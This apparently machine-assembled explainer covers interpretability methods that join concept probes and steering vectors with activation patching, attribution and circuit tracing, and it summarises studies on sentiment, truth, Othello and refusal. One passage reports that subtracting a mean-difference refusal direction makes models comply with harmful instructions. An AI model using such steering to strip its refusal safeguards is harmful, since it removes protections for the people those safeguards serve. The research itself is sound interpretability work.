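# Combining concept reading with mechanism analysis in the interpretability of neural networks

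## What are concept reading and mechanism analysis, and how can they be joined?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Training sets the network's billions of numerical weights automatically, and nobody writes down what any of them is for, so researchers have to work it out by studying the trained network.

Researchers interpret language models in two main ways. In concept reading, they start from a property that people already have a name for, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement, and look for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In mechanism analysis, they start from the network's parts and try to work out which of them compute a given output, and what they pass to one another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues,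 2025) describes the contrast as finding components for given roles versus finding the roles of given components. Each approach misses much of what the other provides, which is the main reason to combine them.

### The residual stream

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, applies a nonlinear function to the vector at a single position. Both kinds add their output to the stream instead of replacing it, so after layer $\ell$ the stream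 at a position is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the vectors that the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this sum and showed that the attention term is itself a sum, with one independent contribution from each head. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the likelier the token is to come next.

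Because $h_\ell$ is a sum, its dot product with any direction $w$ splits exactly into one share for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP. If the total is 6, a single head in layer 9 might have contributed 5 and an MLP in layer 11 might have contributed −2. When $w$ comes from the unembedding, the total is a token's logit and the split is called direct logit attribution, a standard technique that *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) applies to verb agreement. (The model also rescales the stream before using it, and analysts usually hold that scale fixed.) The same arithmetic works when $w$ stands for a concept instead of an output token.

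*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that each term in the sum depends nonlinearly on the terms before it. If an experimenter adds a vector $v$ at layer 10, the stream at layer 20 is not simply the old stream plus $v$, because every MLP and rescaling step in between acts on a changed input. The sum therefore describes a completed run exactly, but it can't be relied on to predict the effect of an intervention.

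### Reading concepts

Why look for directions, when one could inspect the vector's coordinates one by one? Elhage and colleagues note that the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status: one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave identically. Inside the MLPs single neurons do have a special status, but they often respond to several unrelated things. So researchers work with the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in its strong version as

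$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction that represents one concept, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that concept on the current input. If the hypothesis holds, the dot product $\phi_i \cdot h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of $\phi_i$ to $h$ should push the model's behaviour towards that concept. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. Known counterexamples include concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces.

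The most common way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe. The experimenter collects labeled texts (true or false, for example), runs the model on them, and saves the residual stream at one layer and one position, often the last token. A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, then learns a weight vector $w$ that separates the two groups, and the experimenter tests it on held-out texts. The probe score, $w \cdot h$, is a single number for one prompt at one position, while accuracy summarizes the probe's performance over a whole dataset. One reason to keep the classifier simple, noted in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that a more complex one might infer features that the network never uses.

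The difference-in-means direction needs no training at all. One averages the activations of the texts that have the property, averages those of the texts that lack it, and subtracts:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Either kind of direction can serve as a steering vector $s$, which the experimenter adds to the stream while the model runs:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha s$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the steering. Refusal is a well-studied case. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) take 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compute the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets. When they add this vector at every token position, the model tends to refuse harmless requests, and when they subtract it, the model tends to comply with harmful ones.

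A good probe and a good steering vector for the same concept generally point in different directions. The difference comes from how activations spread within each class. Suppose that positive reviews vary a lot in length, and that their activations spread out widely along a direction that tracks length. That spread adds noise to the probe's score, so the probe does better if it tilts away from that direction, whereas the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ ignores the spread. In the ideal case the best probe is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the plain mean difference, and tested them on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They held the disturbance to unrelated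 text constant, so that no direction could steer better just because it was applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was.

High probe accuracy shows that a linear classifier can extract information about the concept from that layer, unless the probe scored well by memorising which words go with which label. Control tasks, which give words random labels, measure how much of the score comes from memorising. The larger problem is that the network may not use the information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test for this by Elazar and colleagues, which finds the direction with a probe, deletes it from the activations, and checks whether the model's performance drops.

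Recent results suggest that this worry matters in practice. According to *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), ordinary probes put weight on directions that predict the label but have little effect downstream. Confining a probe to directions with a large downstream effect made it much better as a steering vector and only slightly worse at detection. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical errors by language models and found no correlation between the probe's confidence on a case and the effect of steering on that case ($r = -0.002$).

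Steering is stronger evidence than probing in one respect, because it intervenes on the model. If adding a vector along a direction changes the model's behaviour, that direction has a causal effect. But the intervention is artificial, and the model may not use that direction in normal operation. Steering also doesn't show how the added vector changes the output.

### Finding mechanisms

Mechanism analysis relies on interventions from the start. The basic one is activation patching. Take the prompts "The key on the table" and "The keys on the table", after which the model should prefer "is" and "are" respectively. The experimenter runs the model on both and stores the activations. Then comes a third run, on the first prompt again, in which one component's activation is replaced by the stored value from the second prompt while everything downstream computes as usual. With $M$ as the metric,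 here the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", the effect of component $c$ is

$$s_c = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{run with } c \text{ patched})$$

A large value means that the component carried something the answer depended on. Experimenters also patch in the other direction, restoring a clean activation to a corrupted run to see whether the right answer comes back. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention as other names for the method.

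Patching needs a separate run for every component or connection, and a large model has a great many of them. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate:

$$s_c \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_c}\cdot\left(h_c^{\text{original}} - h_c^{\text{other}}\right)$$

The first factor is a gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the activation $h_c$ changes, and the second is the size of the swap. Barez and colleagues report that, in the version that scores connections, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all of them. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from a single point, so it can be wrong where the network's response is nonlinear. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two runs. More generally, "attribution" means any estimate of how much each component contributed to a chosen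 number.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that account for a behaviour. The standard small example is induction. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a two-layer transformer with no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found two attention heads that together make this prediction. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the first B. At the second B, the later head uses that information to find C and raises its logit.

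To test a proposed circuit, researchers set every connection outside it to its value from the other run and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The usual score is faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model (the $M$ here is the model), $m(C)$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the metric with nothing intact. A score of 1 means that the circuit recovers the whole effect. Real circuits seldom manage this while staying small. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and large models often have redundant pathways for the same job.

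There is also a problem of vocabulary. A circuit whose nodes are "head 7 in layer 9" and "the MLP in layer 12" locates a computation without saying what it is about. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to supply more meaningful nodes. An SAE is a small network trained, without labels, to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

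The list $z$ is several times longer than $h$, but almost all its entries are zero on any one input. A dictionary feature consists of a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$, which gives its strength. Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once.

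A transcoder looks similar but has a different job. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, again mostly zero, and $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the output. An SAE describes what is in the stream at one point, while a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, one can follow contributions from feature to feature and draw them as an attribution graph for a single prompt.

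Dictionary features are unlabeled, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. The dictionary is also somewhat arbitrary. According to Barez and colleagues, training the same SAE from two different random starting points often produces dictionaries that share fewer than half of their features.

### Four ways to join them

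Concept reading is often called "top-down" because it starts from a high-level notion and looks for traces of it in the activations. Mechanism analysis is called "bottom-up" because it starts from neurons, heads and connections and works towards behaviour. *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents the two as complementary, and even the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, which argues for the top-down side, allows that combinations could be interesting. "Middle-out" fits work that starts from an internal representation, such as a concept direction or a dictionary feature, and traces back to the components that produced it and forward to the outputs it affects. These labels are loose, since a dictionary feature comes from a bottom-up procedure but people then use it much as they would a concept.

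One way to combine concept reading with mechanism analysis is to trace back from a concept direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) gives an example of why this is needed. A model processes a neutral sentence that quotes a toxic message, and its next word is the harmless "removed". A probe can detect the toxicity, but it cannot identify the features that raised its score. An attribution graph that starts from "removed" doesn't identify them either, because the concept never reached the output. The same tracing method can find them if it starts from the probe score $w \cdot h$ instead of a logit. This also lets mechanism analysis explain more than the model's next word.

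Another way is to build probes on dictionary features, by training the classifier on $z$ instead of $h$. An ordinary probe's weight vector has thousands of entries, none of which means much alone, so it is hard to tell whether the probe detects truth or some accident of the dataset. When the weights are on dictionary features, a person can at least inspect what each weight applies to. Training on labelled data also helps to identify the few features, among many thousands in the dictionary, that matter for a named concept. A related method splits an existing probe's direction into SAE features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this with a true/false probe and then removed features to see whether the model's behaviour changed. The features that aligned best with the probe's direction were often the wrong ones. Selecting features by how active they were as well as by alignment flipped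 the behaviour nearly three times as often. Researchers therefore still need to intervene on the features in a readable list to check that they affect the model's behaviour.

The third combination uses circuit analysis to explain how a steering vector takes effect. Steering can work well even when nobody knows which components respond to the added vector, but its failures are then hard to diagnose. Cheng and colleagues treat the steered and unsteered runs as the two runs of a patching experiment and look for the connections that carry the difference. Circuit work has mostly depended on carefully matched pairs of prompts with one-word answers. Here the prompt stays the same and the steering vector provides the contrast, so the method can also handle whole generated responses.

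The last approach begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them and then adding the third. The intermediate sum is a variable in this algorithm, and the task is to find the part of the network that represents it. A probe might decode the sum from a layer that doesn't use it, while patching might show that a layer matters without showing that it holds the sum. An interchange intervention tests both whether the candidate part holds the sum and whether the network uses it. It replaces the part's value with the value it had on another input and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. When no single component matches the variable, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace of the activations to swap.

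## Which parts of a model write the concept that a probe reads?

A linear probe turns an activation into a single number, and researchers can trace where that number came from. Like a logit, the probe score splits into one share per component, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that the same holds for any linear function of the residual stream. For a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, at one token position,

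$$w\cdot h_\ell + b \;=\; w\cdot h_0 \;+ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{heads, MLPs}} w\cdot c_i \;+\; b$$

where $c_i$ is the vector that component $i$ adds at that position. The number $w\cdot c_i$ is the component's direct attribution to the probe. Computing it takes one ordinary run of the model, with no intervention.

Suppose that a sentiment probe after layer 10 gives a score of 2.5 at the last token of a positive review, with an offset of zero. The split might be

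$$2.5 = \underbrace{0.1}_{\text{embedding}} + \underbrace{2.0}_{\text{head 7.3}} + \underbrace{0.6}_{\text{head 8.1}} - \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{MLP 9}} + \underbrace{0.3}_{\text{the rest}}$$

Head 7.3 (head 3 of layer 7) contributes most of the score, and MLP 9 lowers it. Explaining why the probe classifies this review as positive also requires comparing each component's contribution with its contribution on a matched prompt or its average over the dataset. If head 7.3 also contributed 2.0 on negative reviews, it would only add a constant, and the difference between the two classes would have to come from other components.

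Many experimenters standardise the activations before they train the probe, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its spread, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does. This is easy to undo by folding the division into the probe's weights and the subtraction into its constant term, which no component of the model wrote.

Layer normalisation is more awkward. A probe on the raw stream splits exactly, but some probes take the stream after the model has rescaled it, and the scale factor $\sigma(h)$ depends on the whole vector. Holding $\sigma$ at its value from that run turns the rescaling into a plain division. The shares then add up again, but they leave out any effect that a component has through the scale. Say the unscaled sum is 5 and $\sigma$ is 2, for a score of 2.5. A component that writes at right angles to $w$ gets a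 share of zero. If removing it shrinks $\sigma$ to 1.6, though, the score rises to about 3.1. (Gemma 2 models also normalise the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the stream. There the vector to measure is the one that comes out of that extra step.)

The same arithmetic can divide each component's share further. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its share can be split by source token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) computes one score per head and another per source token for probes that predict which relation a text expresses. An MLP's output is a sum over neurons, and a neuron's share is its activation times the dot product of $w$ with the vector the neuron writes. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses this method to rank neurons by how strongly they push the residual stream towards an emotion direction.

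### Patching with the probe score as the metric

The example also includes head 5.2, whose direct attribution is zero. When the experimenter replaces its output with the value from a negative review, the score still falls by 1.8, from 2.5 to 0.7, because head 5.2 feeds head 7.3. Head 5.2 might write to an earlier token from which head 7.3 copies, or it might write in a direction orthogonal to $w$ and change where head 7.3 attends. Either way, head 7.3's share drops from 2.0 to 0.2. Direct attribution finds the component that made the final write but misses the earlier components that write depended on.

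The experiment is ordinary activation patching with the probe score in place of a logit:

$$s_c = w\cdot h_\ell^{\text{original}} - w\cdot h_\ell^{\text{with } c \text{ patched}}$$

Attribution patching also works with the probe's score as its target. The gradient of the score at the probe's layer is $w$, and backpropagation gives the gradients at earlier components. Palit and colleagues build whole attribution graphs for this score.

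Unlike direct shares, patching effects don't add up to the score. Heads 5.2 and 7.3 are two steps on one path, so patching either one removes roughly the same 2 points. To check that the path runs through head 7.3, the experimenter can patch only the input that head 7.3 receives from head 5.2. Patching a component can also change the outputs of later ones. If MLP 9's −0.5 is partly a response to what head 7.3 wrote, patching head 7.3 will lower the score by less than 2.0. Other components may also compensate for a missing one, which is called self-repair.

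Raw differences in a probe score are hard to compare between probes, so it helps to report how much of the gap between two runs a patch closes, as a percentage. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how models assemble words that the tokenizer has split. It patches a component from a run in which the assembly worked into one in which it failed, and measures how much closer this brings a late-layer vector to its value in the successful run. At 0 per cent the patch changed nothing, and at 100 per cent it fully restored the word's representation.

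Circuit studies usually patch for the model's output, but this can miss heads that carry a concept. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the heads that carry the concept "antonym". Patching for the next word picked out nearly the same heads whether the prompts were in English only or also included French and multiple-choice versions (89 per cent overlap in the top 100). But many heads that scored high on a separate measure of the concept scored low on patching. An internal metric can find such heads, but according to the paper, the information they carry probably plays only a small part in choosing the next word, because patching for that word misses them. An experimenter who cares about behaviour therefore has to run both metrics and compare the results.

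### Probe weights and the direction the model writes

The analysis so far takes the probe's weights $w$ as given. But these weights tilt away from nuisances such as the length of a review, as the previous section explained, so they can differ from the direction along which the model writes the concept. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier with brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls the weights a filter and the written direction a pattern.

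Their simplest example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up the disturbance alone. For activations, this means the concept lies along $(1,0)$ and the nuisance along $(1,1)$, so a concept of strength $s$ and a nuisance of strength $d$ give the activation $(s+d,\ d)$. The best probe is $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the nuisance and leaves $s$. This probe puts half of its weight on the second coordinate, which does not depend on the concept.

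This is a problem for attribution. Suppose a review has sentiment $s=2$ and length $d=3$, and three heads write to the residual stream. Head A writes the sentiment, and heads B and C each write one coordinate of the length.

| Component | Vector written | Share with the probe $(1,-1)$ | Share with the concept direction $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A (sentiment) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Head B (length) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
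| Head C (length) | (0, 3) | −3 | 0 |
| Total | (5, 3) | 2 | 5 |

The probe gives the right total but a misleading breakdown by head. Head C seems to lower the positive sentiment score the most, though it writes only length information. With the true concept direction, head C correctly gets zero, but head B still gets 3, and the total is now wrong because it mixes length into the sentiment score.

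With labelled data, one can avoid this problem by averaging each head's output over the positive reviews, subtracting its average over the negative ones, and then taking the dot product. As long as length is unrelated to sentiment, the contributions of heads B and C cancel to zero and head A keeps its share, whichever of the two directions one uses. The method fails if the positive reviews are longer. Even when it works, the result explains the difference between two classes of text but not any single prompt.

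Haufe and colleagues give a formula for getting from the filter to the pattern:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\text{Var}(w\cdot h)}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Put simply, each entry of $a$ measures how far that coordinate moves together with the probe score. In the example the nuisance direction $(1,1)$ is at right angles to $w$, so it drops out and $a$ comes to $(1,0)$, as it should. Haufe and colleagues warn that the pattern is only as good as the probe behind it. If the probe has latched onto something other than the concept, the formula will faithfully return the direction of that other thing.

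The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ from the previous section estimates the written direction without any probe, and how closely a probe's weights match it varies widely. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning would produce the right answer if patched into a prompt that asks for the answer alone. The patterns computed from these probes had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the mean differences, but for the raw probe weights the figures were only 0.30 and 0.23. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the weights of a sentiment probe and the mean difference in the first layer of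 GPT-2 small. They had trained the probe on adjectives in one fixed sentence template, which leaves little nuisance variation for a probe to cancel, so such a close match may not hold on varied, natural text.

### Sentiment, truth and board states

Three early studies, all from 2023, tried to connect a concept direction to the mechanisms around it. They all used models that are small or old by today's standards.

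Tigges and colleagues had GPT-2 small continue short film reviews. Each review describes a movie with an adjective and a verb of the same sentiment, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", and ends with "Conclusion: This movie is". They searched for the circuit with an output metric, the logit difference between words like "great" and words like "terrible", and found nine heads. Heads 7.1 and 7.5 attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and the verb, and write sentiment onto "movie". At the end of the prompt, head 8.5 mainly reads what these two heads wrote there. Heads 10.1 and 10.4 attend directly to the adjective and the verb, and head 9.2 does some of both. Heads 7.1 and 7.5 are real counterparts of head 5.2 in the example above. They write at an earlier token, so their direct attribution for a probe at the last token would be zero.

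To connect the circuit with the sentiment direction, the team patched the circuit's activations at the adjective and the verb along that direction only. This flipped the model's preference in 58.3 per cent of cases and cut the logit difference by 54.8 per cent. Patching all directions at the same places raised these figures to 97 and 75 per cent. So the sentiment direction carried most of what the circuit passed on, but a substantial part lay outside it. Similarly, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not capture sentiment fully.

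The tendency to collect sentiment on neutral tokens turned out to be general. In short stories with sentences like "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", patching only the commas in Pythia-2.8b lowered the logit difference by 37 per cent, about as much as patching the phrases before them (38 per cent). On real film reviews that the model had classified perfectly, deleting the sentiment direction at every token reduced accuracy to 62 per cent, and deleting it only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Qwen3-8B across 1,036 concepts, where from the eighth layer on the signal was clearest at punctuation marks and weakest at content words. Attribution should therefore cover several positions, because the parts of the model that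 write what a probe reads at the word "superb" differ from those that write what it reads at the comma after it.

Tigges and colleagues also looked briefly at neurons. A few neurons in GPT-2 small write strongly along the sentiment direction, and one in layer 3 is active on "hesitate" after a negation. The neuron's input is also a dot product, so they could split it into contributions from earlier components. Comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate", they traced most of the difference in input to three heads and the layer 2 MLP. They describe these examples as anecdotal, and their circuit analysis leaves out MLPs almost entirely.

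In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used patching first, to decide where to train probes for truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They measured the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Three groups of activations mattered: those on the city name, those on the end of the statement with its full stop, and those on the final token of the prompt. The first group presumably represents the city and the last represents the answer, so they trained their probes on the group at the full stop, as the likely location of the truth value. Because they patched the whole residual stream, the experiment identifies a token and a layer but not which heads or MLPs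 wrote the truth value there.

Their comparison of directions is more useful here. They trained probes on statements about cities, then added or subtracted the probes' directions while the model judged statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats a false statement like a true one.

| Direction, trained on cities | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
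|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The gap is very large in the 13B model, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. It mostly disappears in the 70B model. Part of the gap may come from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the directions. They scaled each one so that, according to its own probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. This makes the logistic regression vector shorter than the mean difference whenever the two point in different directions. But Sadeghi and Becker controlled for strength and found that the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

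A result from Marks and Tegmark is a reason for caution about treating a strong causal effect as proof that a direction represents the concept. They also computed a direction from the mean difference between probable and improbable text unrelated to facts. In the 13B model, this direction turned false into true with a score of 0.70, close to that of the direction trained on cities. Probability and truth correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so the test could hardly separate the two.

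The Othello work best shows what a linear direction makes possible. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, with no board and no rules, and recovered the state of the board with nonlinear probes after linear ones failed. A nonlinear probe's output can't be divided into one contribution per component, so these probes couldn't show which components wrote the board state. Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because of the choice of labels. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, a linear probe on the last layer they tested was right 74.4 per cent of the time. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, accuracy rose to 99.5 per cent. Adding these directions to the stream also changed which moves the model predicted. Its predictions averaged 0.10 errors per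 altered board, against 2.72 without the intervention.

Nanda and colleagues then traced the "empty" direction to its source. Each token names a square, so a square is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared. They multiplied each move's embedding by the matrices of the first-layer heads, which gives the vector that a head writes when it attends to that move in any game. Its average cosine with the "empty" direction was −0.862, so these heads write "played", the opposite of "empty". Consistent with this, probe accuracy rose from 76.8 per cent before the first attention layer to 98.9 per cent straight after it. As a second check, they compared 4,569 games that contained a given move with versions that didn't, and projected each head's output onto the "empty" direction. Some heads responded only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

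The result is very clean, but it covers only the easiest of the three labels. "Mine" and "yours" depend on captures all over the board, and for these the paper offers clues but not a complete trace. The board also doesn't account for everything the model does. Late in the game, correct moves often appear in earlier layers than the correct board does, which suggests a shortcut. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a model with one layer and one head that represents the board linearly and plays legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, but changing that representation has no effect on its moves. One could trace every component that writes the board in such a model without learning anything about how it plays. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board from seven language models with accuracies up to 99 per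 cent, which makes the representation look robust but isn't evidence about whether the models use it.

### Larger and newer models

*From Concepts to Components* (2025) described most work on attention heads as limited to narrow behaviours such as retrieval, and aimed to attribute arbitrary concepts to heads. Since then, researchers have applied these methods to open models with 7 billion or more parameters, often in combination. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals when the model lacks the knowledge to answer with refusals of harmful requests. It ranks heads by their average direct contribution to a refusal direction, then removes or patches the top five and measures the change in the projection onto that same direction, with randomly chosen heads as a baseline. It also switches off each MLP in turn.

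A head can contribute a lot to a concept because it writes large vectors in many directions or because its output is closely aligned with the concept, and a single attribution number does not separate these cases. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) plots both the size and the alignment of every head's output in Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, and marks the heads where patching has a statistically significant effect on the answer.

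For refusal, many components apparently write the concept, rather than a handful of heads as in GPT-2. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, split up the writes onto a refusal direction and found that the leading head accounted for 11.7 per cent, that it took 67 heads to reach 80 per cent, and that MLPs supplied 38 per cent. A list of the top five heads would leave out most of the writes. The comparison with GPT-2's nine heads isn't quite fair, because Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose effect on the output exceeded a threshold, but it does suggest that "which head writes the concept?" may be the wrong question for larger models.

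Scherbakov and colleagues give the broadest picture, analysing whole layers instead of individual heads. They had language models write pairs of stories that differ in one concept, such as honesty versus deception, and took the difference in mean activations as the concept's direction. Then they split that difference into the contributions of the embedding, each attention layer and each MLP. This is the averaged version of the attribution described above, so irrelevant features that the paired stories share cancel out. In tests on 259 concepts, the contributions added up to the full difference to within 1 per cent.

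In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the MLPs wrote against the final concept direction in layers 9 to 18 and in favour of it from layer 19. They switched at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 23 in Gemma-2-9b, also about halfway through each model. In all three models, the switch was within one layer of where steering expressed the concept most strongly, so the team could predict the best steering layer that closely from the MLPs' writes alone, without steering experiments.

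The middle MLPs' negative shares mostly reflect a general shrinking of the stream, rather than suppression specific to honesty, deception and the other concepts. Each pair of stories also shares a situation (the same characters and setting, say), and the MLPs shrank the direction for that situation almost exactly as much as the direction for the concept. At layer 10, the relative change was −0.098 for the situation and −0.096 for the concept. When the team nudged the input of that layer's MLP along various directions, its output opposed nearly all of them, and it opposed random directions (−0.34) more strongly than concept directions (−0.19). The −0.5 of MLP 9 in the example could have the same cause, but checking this would require the same measurement on unrelated directions.

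## Can a whole circuit be traced back from a probe instead of an output word?

Splitting a probe score among heads and MLPs shows which of them raised it, but not what they were responding to. An attribution graph uses smaller parts called dictionary features, which people can try to label, and traces the target back through them over several steps to the words of the prompt. Palit and colleagues call this method Concept-Targeted Attribution when the target is a probe score.

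### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the current form of the method at the AI company Anthropic. They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. A feature of an ordinary transcoder contributes to the output of one MLP. A feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to that layer's MLP output and to every later one:

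$$\text{MLP}_\ell \approx \sum_{k\le\ell} D_{k\to\ell}\, z_k$$

Here $z_k$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, and the columns of $D_{k\to\ell}$ are the vectors those features write at layer $\ell$. Because one feature can write at several layers, the graphs are shorter. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a graph built from ordinary transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version put them all in the first layer.

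The next step is to replace all the MLPs with the transcoder. Even with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the modified version of an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measure the gap between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as an "error node". They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the outputs match only because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture.

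With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The strength of the link from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{k} g_t\cdot\left(J_k\, d_{s,k}\right)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_{s,k}$ is the vector it writes at layer $k$, and $J_k$ is the fixed linear map that carries this vector to the place where the target reads the stream. The vector $g_t$ depends on the target. For another feature it is the direction to which that feature responds, and for an output word it is the word's direction in the unembedding. One backward pass from the target gives the strength of all its incoming links, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain in their description of an open-source library for building such graphs. Repeating this for the features it finds gives the whole graph.

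Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output word across all paths combined, then discards the nodes with the least influence. With the default settings, this removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these lead to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because it holds attention fixed.

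### Changing the target

In the earlier quotation example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model's next word is "removed". Suppose that a feature for insults has an activation of 6 on the quotation, and that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the toxicity probe's score at the last token and 0.01 to the logit of "removed". The feature's link to the probe then has a strength of 3, and its link to the word has a strength of 0.06. If the feature has no strong indirect route to the word, pruning removes it from the word's graph, even though it may be the main reason the probe detects toxicity.

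Concept-Targeted Attribution replaces the word's unembedding direction with the probe's direction, so that $g_t = w$, and keeps the rest of the construction the same. This was harder to do in 2025 because the library of Hanna and colleagues could start a trace only from logits or functions of them, such as the difference between two words' logits. A circuit-tracer release in February 2026 added support for starting from any vector the size of the residual stream.

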